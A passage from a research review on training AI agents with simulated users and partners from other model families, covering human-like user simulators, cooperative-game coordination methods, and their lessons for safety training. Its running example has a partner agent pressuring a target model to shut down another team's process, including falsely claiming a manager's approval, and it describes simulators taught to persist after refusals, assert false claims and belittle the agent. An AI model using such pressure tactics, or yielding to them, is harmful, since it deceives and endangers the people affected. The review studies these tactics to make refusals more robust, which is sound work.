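| Random personas | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned user | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Another fine-tuned user, new to all | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistants score almost the same when tested with the plain role-playing user. The assistant trained with plain role-play scores 9.8 points below the one trained with the fine-tuned user when both are tested with the new user in the last row. A developer who tested only with the plain role-playing user would miss this gap.

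The conditions in the middle columns resemble two of the four remedies. Real opening messages, a kind of human-written anchor, recovered 1.7 of the 9.8 points, and random personas, a kind of style randomization, recovered 3.8. Neither came close to matching a partner that had learned from human messages throughout.

The last row somewhat favours the fine-tuned user, because the new user also learned from WildChat conversations, although from a later period and with different chatbots. Suh and colleagues therefore had 283 people work on writing tasks with two assistants side by side. People preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to the untrained one in 58.1% of comparisons, and to the one trained with plain role-play in 57.3%. The assistant trained with plain role-play won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained one, which is no better than chance. Yet the language models'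 scores rose after plain role-play training with every simulator, by 20 points with the simulator used in training and by about 12 with each of the fine-tuned users. Higher scores with simulated users, even unfamiliar ones, therefore don't guarantee an improvement that people notice.

Replacing the role-playing model with stronger Qwen models also did not significantly improve the trained assistants' results on WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users. The researchers did see improvement when they fine-tuned larger models on human messages. They suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently without behaving more like a person.

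Better prompts might narrow the gap. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) uses an automated search to write personas that change a simulated user's tone, pace and willingness to share information, but not its goal. The search favours sets of personas whose conversations resemble human ones and cover much of the human range, so it doesn't settle on one convincing character. Agents fine-tuned on these conversations completed 23% more tasks with live users than those trained with the default simulator. This method varies style much more than changing the temperature does, and it doesn't require retraining the simulator.

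### One realistic partner or several families

These results suggest that a single, more realistic partner could provide some of the benefit that developers expect from using several model families. A person may answer vaguely, change their mind or ignore a question, so a simulator that learned from people exposes the agent to a wide range of reactions. Role-playing models from different families might use different wording but all be cooperative. In that case, adding families would change the signature without better preparing the agent for a partner that withholds information.

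So far, practice with human-like users seems to prepare an agent for model partners too, which matters because the unseen partners in a company may be other models rather than people. In Suh and colleagues' tests, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user did at least as well with the role-playing models as the assistants trained with those models. Phan and colleagues' agent improved its performance with five commercial models playing users. Learning to handle difficult partners seems to do little harm to an agent's performance with easy ones.

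Nobody has compared one realistic partner with a mixture of model families. Phan and colleagues never mixed simulated users in one training run, and Suh and colleagues' main comparison used only Qwen simulators. A mixture might still add something that realism can't, such as the different tools and message formats that agents use with one another. A developer could also combine the two approaches by fine-tuning models from several families on human messages and using all of them.

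Simulated customers can also be more stubborn than real ones. In one retail task, the customer was supposed to be reluctant to share personal information. A real person playing the role objected once and then gave a name and postcode, while MIMESIS-9B kept refusing until it asked to be transferred to someone else. An agent trained with many such users could learn to give up on customers who would share their information if told why it was needed.

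### Safety training with an unseen partner

*LOGIGEN* and *MIMESIS* measure whether an agent completes its task, not whether it behaves safely. An agent that works poorly with an unfamiliar partner might complete fewer harmful requests as well as fewer harmless ones, but it might also misunderstand a request and do damage that no one asked for. Zeng and colleagues penalised attempts to break the rules during training, but they report only task success for their test with GPT-4.1. Counting attempted violations with each user would have measured safety more directly.

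WaltzRL, a safety method from October 2025, trains two models together, a conversation agent that answers the user and a feedback agent that advises it on its answers. The feedback agent learns to advise one particular conversation agent, so it is unknown whether its advice would make an agent from another family safer. The researchers leave a feedback agent that works with any partner to future work.

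No published safety-training experiment with simulated users or other agents appears to report results for partners from a model family held out of training. Zhang and Yang's privacy simulation comes closest, but it did not train the defending model.

A refusal could overfit in the same way as a sales pitch. In the running example, suppose the target trains by reinforcement learning with a Llama model as the reporting agent, and that this model drops its request after one firm refusal. The target would earn full reward by refusing once, and would also score perfectly in a test with Llama, but it would get no practice in refusing twice. A Qwen agent might respond to the first refusal by claiming that a manager has approved the shutdown, and the target's training would not show what it would do then.

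Phan and colleagues taught MIMESIS-9B, among other behaviours, to keep asking for something after hearing that the rules forbid it, to present a false claim as an established fact, and to belittle the agent to put pressure on it. A partner that did these things while asking the target to shut down another team's process would give the target practice in refusing under pressure. Researchers have so far used simulators of this kind to train agents to be more useful, but have not tested whether they would also make agents keep refusing with unseen partners.

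## Partner diversity against task diversity in cooperative games

For more than a decade, researchers have worked on training agents to play cooperative games with unfamiliar partners. In this problem, which they call zero-shot coordination, agents trained separately have to cooperate the first time they meet. Most approaches vary the partners in training, much as a developer might draw safety data from several model families. Some recent work varies the task instead.

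### Self-play, cross-play and arbitrary conventions

A small game from *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* by Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) shows the difficulty. A red and a blue agent start on opposite sides of a grid, with one goal square above them and one below. Each agent loses one point per step, but also earns three points per step while the two are on different goal squares. The goals are three steps away and the game lasts 100 steps. Agents that split up each lose three points on the way and then gain a net two points per step for 97 steps, for a total of 191. If both go to the same square and stay there, each loses 100 points.

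| Points for each agent | Blue goes up | Blue goes down |
|---|---|---|
| Red goes up | −100 | 191 |
| Red goes down | 191 | −100 |

In self-play, an agent trains with a copy of itself. Agents in one training run may learn "red goes up, blue goes down" while agents in another learn the reverse, and both score 191. Cross-play pairs agents from separate runs. If each run is equally likely to produce either rule, half the pairs score 191 and half score −100, for an average of 45.5.

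*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) describes a convention as a feature of two agents' joint behaviour that is enough for them to coordinate if both know it, such as driving on the right. A convention is arbitrary if another would work just as well. Self-play gives an agent no reason to learn the alternatives, because neither partner gains by abandoning a convention that already works. The drop from self-play to cross-play resembles a held-out gap, but it measures lost reward rather than unsafe behaviour.

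### Fictitious Co-Play

DJ Strouse and colleagues introduced Fictitious Co-Play in 2021. The method first trains several agents by self-play from different random starting points and saves copies of each one early, midway and at the end of training. It then freezes these copies and trains a new agent, the cooperator, with all of them as partners. The separate runs are supposed to supply different conventions, and the early copies supply less skilled partners. If $S(p, \pi, m)$ is the expected score of cooperator $\pi$ with partner $p$ on task $m$, training maximises

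$$J_{\text{partners}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim P}\big[S(p, \pi, m)\big]$$

where $P$ is the set of saved partners and the task stays the same. In the goal game, the cooperator could learn to go up when its partner goes down, and down when its partner goes up.

The method works only if the separate runs differ. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *POPGEN* with a game in which two agents score by meeting at any one of four landmarks. Sets of four self-play agents covered only 2.8 of the four landmarks on average, and in one set all four agents preferred the same landmark. Adding earlier copies of the agents helps little, because they mostly do the same thing less skilfully.

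The researchers found the same weakness in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, fetch dishes and serve soup. The self-play partners spent most of their time carrying onions, so the cooperators trained with them rarely loaded any themselves. Safety data could have this problem too. If Llama, Qwen and Mistral models all use a deadline to justify a shutdown, a dataset drawn from all three families still teaches the target model about only one pretext.

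Sriraman and colleagues correct for such overlap by grouping partners according to how well they score with one another. They choose a group at random, then a partner from that group, so a common convention no longer dominates training. A developer could similarly group requests by pretext and sample equally from each group, regardless of which model wrote the requests.

### Varying the kitchen instead of the partner

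Jha and colleagues kept self-play and varied the task, so that training maximises

$$J_{\text{tasks}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim M}\big[S(\pi, \pi, m)\big]$$

where $M$ is a large set of tasks. In the goal game, they moved the starting positions and goals in every episode and left the original arrangement out of training. Agents from separate runs then scored 0.931 on that arrangement, on a scale where 191 points equals 0.955. They scored 0.966 on 100 other new arrangements. Agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play did worse on the original arrangement, even though they had practised on it, and failed on the new ones.

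A rule such as "red goes up" is useless when the goals may be to the left and right. The agent has to pay attention to where the goals are and what its partner is doing, which also helps with a new partner. But varying the task did not remove every arbitrary choice. When the researchers added a second, equally good pair of goals, the score on the original arrangement fell to 0.404, compared with 0.251 for the agents trained with varied partners.

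The main experiment used Overcooked. A program took the walls of five standard kitchens and placed the pots, onions, plates and serving counters at random, which can produce up to $1.16 \times 10^{17}$ kitchens. The researchers trained every method for three billion steps. They compared the result with Fictitious Co-Play and E3T, a self-play method that makes the partner's actions partly random and trains the agent to predict them.

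Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored zero on 100 new kitchens, but this comparison is one-sided because each of those agents had trained in a single kitchen. The five standard kitchens are a better test of whether varying the task prepares an agent for new partners. The agents trained across kitchens had the highest average cross-play score there, even though they hadn't practised in those five kitchens and the agents trained by the other methods had. The standard kitchens weren't entirely new to the agents trained across kitchens, however, since their training kitchens had the same walls.

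Cross-play within one method can overstate how well agents cooperate if every run happens to learn the same habit. The researchers therefore paired agents trained by different methods. With these partners, the agents trained across kitchens did about as well as the agents trained with varied partners. That is still impressive for agents in unfamiliar kitchens, but it suggests that their advantage is smaller with partners trained by other methods.

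Eighty people then played with the agents, 40 in each of the two hardest standard kitchens. The agents trained across kitchens scored significantly higher than those trained with Fictitious Co-Play but lower than E3T, which had practised in the test kitchens. People still rated the agents trained across kitchens as more adaptable and less frustrating than the others, and collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that these agents may lose points by adapting to people who play badly.

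Varying both the task and the partner worked worse than varying the task alone. When the researchers added E3T's random partner actions to training across kitchens, the average score in the standard kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. During training, the combined method earned about half as much reward in the same number of steps. The researchers think it needs larger networks and more training, so the result mainly shows that varying both at once can be too much for a fixed training budget.

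### Partners that do different things

PopGen varies what the partners do instead of relying on random starting points. A Gemini model writes many descriptions of possible partners, such as a cook who specialises in bringing onions to the pot, and then selects the best. The model turns each description into a short program that plays the game, then reviews recordings of the games to check whether the program behaves as described. A second Gemini model suggests corrections.

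Teiletche and colleagues trained cooperators with four such partners in each of four games. They compared these cooperators with others trained on finished self-play agents, on Fictitious Co-Play's mixture of skill levels, and on populations from MEP and CoMeDi. MEP rewards partners for acting differently from one another, and CoMeDi rewards each new partner for being incompatible with the earlier ones. The test partners were four programs per game that the researchers specified in advance without a language model. The table gives the average reward with each method's own training partners, then with the test partners.

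| Training partners | Meeting at a landmark | Collecting food | Hunting prey | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished self-play agents | 1.60, then 1.01 | 0.78, then 0.81 | 1.36, then 1.21 | 134, then 63 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 1.68, then 0.93 | 0.80, then 0.80 | 1.31, then 1.27 | 157, then 41 |
| MEP | 1.32, then 1.45 | 0.65, then 0.72 | 1.31, then 1.30 | 126, then 34 |
| CoMeDi | 1.51, then 1.56 | 0.48, then 0.59 | 0.88, then 1.02 | 313, then 86 |
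| PopGen | 1.64, then 1.70 | 0.94, then 0.87 | 1.71, then 1.59 | 212, then 121 |

PopGen had the highest average score with new partners in every game. In the landmark game and Overcooked, its lead over CoMeDi could be due to chance, because the scores varied a lot across the five training runs. CoMeDi did much better with the two Overcooked partners that only serve soup, averaging 141 and 112, while PopGen averaged 53 with each.

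The Overcooked column is another reason not to judge a method by the gap alone. PopGen lost 91 points with new partners, while the cooperator trained with finished self-play agents lost only 70, but PopGen still scored almost twice as high with new partners.

Another experiment separates the number of partners from their variety. Each cooperator trained with eight partners, made up of one, two, three, four, six or eight distinct programs and copies of them. With one or two distinct programs, every cooperator scored close to zero with at least one test partner. The worst score rose sharply from three programs onwards, reaching an average of up to 39. The measured variety of the descriptions levelled off after four programs.

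One language model family wrote all of PopGen's partners, so a single generator can produce useful variety if the developer asks for different behaviours and checks that the results differ. However, the test may favour PopGen because its training partners and the test partners were all programs with easily described roles, whereas the other methods trained with neural network partners. Teiletche and colleagues did not test the cooperators with people or compare PopGen with varying the task.

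### A change in how the partners were made

Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) tested what happens when test partners come from a different procedure than the training partners. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, two players must work together to land a spacecraft, with one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters.

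The researchers built partners with some human limits. Each partner sees the spacecraft roughly 80 to 110 milliseconds late, takes another 60 to 80 milliseconds to press a control, and then must wait before acting again. It also misses small changes in speed and tilt. These limits vary from partner to partner.

In a pilot where 20 people flew the spacecraft alone, the limited partners played more like the people than the unlimited agents did. Their distance from the human group, on a combined measure of 22 features, was 4.12, compared with 7.41 for the unlimited agents. Two random halves of the human group were typically 1.19 apart, so the limited partners were still easy to distinguish from people.

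The researchers then trained main-engine agents with four sources of partners. The first was the limited partners, and the second was Fictitious Co-Play, with 15 self-play runs saved at three skill levels. The third was population-based training, in which each of 46 agents learned with the other 45. In the fourth, two agents learned together. All the test partners were new, except for one in each test of the agents trained as a pair.

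| How the training partners were made | Score with new partners made the same way | Score with partners made in the other three ways | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like limits | 203.4 | 266.6 | +63.1 (23.1 to 125.3) |
| Population-based training | 277.9 | 242.9 | −34.9 (−58.3 to −15.8) |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 280.1 | 232.6 | −47.6 (−70.7 to −28.9) |
| Learning together | 242.7 | 222.7 | −19.9 (−51.1 to +5.5) |

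An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play does well with new partners as long as they were produced by the same procedure. It is biased toward a whole class of partners instead of a single partner. A developer who trains on requests from three model families and tests on new requests from those same families could miss a similar bias.

The drops in the table overstate this bias because the human-limited partners were the hardest for every agent, and they count towards the second score for Fictitious Co-Play but not for the agent that trained with them. The published averages imply that the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored about 258 with partners from the two other conventional procedures, about 22 points below its score with partners of its own kind. With the human-limited partners it scored about 183, a loss of 97 points. But even the agent trained with human-limited partners scored only 203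 with them, so most of that loss reflects how difficult these partners are. The agent from population-based training lost only about 10 points with the other conventional partners.

The large gain for the agent trained with human-limited partners has the same explanation. When Simmons and colleagues compared agents on kinds of partners that none of them had trained with, this agent did no better than those trained by Fictitious Co-Play or population-based training. A study with 100 human players was still to come, so it is not yet known whether the human-like limits help agents play with people.

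### Language models without any practice

Language models can play a game from a written description, without training on it. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave several models a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob tries to guess which. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points. She can also give up five points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game, which earns the pair one point. Bob can guess, which earns the pair ten points if he is right and loses them ten if he is wrong, or decline to guess, which earns them half a point.

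Removing the wall guarantees five points. If Bob understands the light as Alice meant it with probability $q$ and always guesses, using the light earns

$$10q - 10(1-q) = 20q - 10$$

on average, which is more than five only if $q$ is above 75%. Without an agreed code, $q$ is 50% and the light earns nothing on average.

Gemini 3 Pro used the light anyway, with "on" for cat, which worked when it played with copies of itself. GPT-5.2 took "on" to mean dog. In its reasoning, each model described its own choice as usual or natural. A developer who tested Gemini only with copies of itself would not notice that its convention fails with a model from another family. Many other pairings also averaged well below five points, although each average comes from only ten games.

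Stronger models did not reliably do better. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think usually removed the wall, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking switched on the light no matter which animal it saw. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

The wording also affected the models' choices, even though the payoffs stayed the same. When a red and a blue light replaced "on" and "off", the GPT models removed the wall more often and Qwen3-14B less often. A German translation made Qwen3-14B even less likely to remove it. This is some evidence that a language model's behaviour towards a partner can depend on how the situation is worded, which is also the concern with family signatures.

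Hayler and colleagues then added a short set of principles to the models' prompts, telling them to avoid any convention they could swap for an equivalent one. With these principles, the models consistently removed the wall. Across nine games, the principles lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate in six and GPT-5.2's in five. They also made the models too cautious in games where the partners needed to build a convention as they played.

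Models from different developers can still work together in a richer game. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested language models on Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited clues. All-Grok 3 Mini teams averaged 14.9 out of a possible 25, and all-o4-mini teams averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and the rest o4-mini scored in between. By contrast, agents trained by reinforcement learning often do much worse in cross-play than in self-play.

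This is preliminary evidence from one pair of older models, and mixed teams might still lose some points to misunderstandings. Hayler and colleagues found such misunderstandings in a smaller version of Hanabi, where one player assumed a convention the other was not following. But a Hanabi clue states a card's colour or number, so it still means something to a partner with different conventions, whereas the light means nothing without a code. A written request to shut down a process is more like the clue, so an unseen partner is unlikely to confuse the target completely. The target may still misjudge what a vague phrase such as "already cleared" implies.

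### From games to safety data

The lesson about coverage applies most directly to safety data. Adding partners helped when they did different things, but copies or less skilled versions of existing partners added little. A developer should therefore count the distinct pretexts and ways of applying pressure in a dataset, as well as the model families. The developer should also test with requests from a different process, such as those that people wrote or agents sent during real work.

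The results on task variety are harder to apply. In the running example, a developer could keep one Llama generator and vary what the reporting agent wants, from stopping a process to deleting a backup or sharing a password. This might teach the target to ask whose property is at stake instead of memorising one kind of request, but any source-label leakage would remain. Moving the pots and onions in Jha and colleagues' experiment made the old habits useless, whereas a new scenario doesn't change Llama's wording in the same way.

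Most of these agents are also very different from a language model. They are small networks that learn from positions and speeds, not prose, over millions or billions of steps. A language model starts with broad knowledge of how people and models write, so it may need less variety to cope with a new partner. It can also pick up cues that don't exist in a grid game. Only the tests of language models involve wording, and those tests didn't train the models with varied partners.

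The greatest difference is the goal. In a cooperative game, both players share one score and can't harm anyone outside the game. The shutdown that the reporting agent asks for would harm another team. If training rewarded only finishing the report on time, more varied partners could make the target better at helping all of them do the wrong thing.

Sriraman and colleagues point out that agents trained in the usual way defer to their partner's convention even when a better one is available, because they have trained only with partners that never change. The researchers add partners that can adapt to some conventions but not others, so the agent has to find out whether it can steer its partner towards a better one. A target that refuses a shutdown and proposes a harmless way to finish the report needs a similar skill. It also needs to keep refusing when the partner won't change, and none of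 these games rewards an agent for refusing to cooperate.
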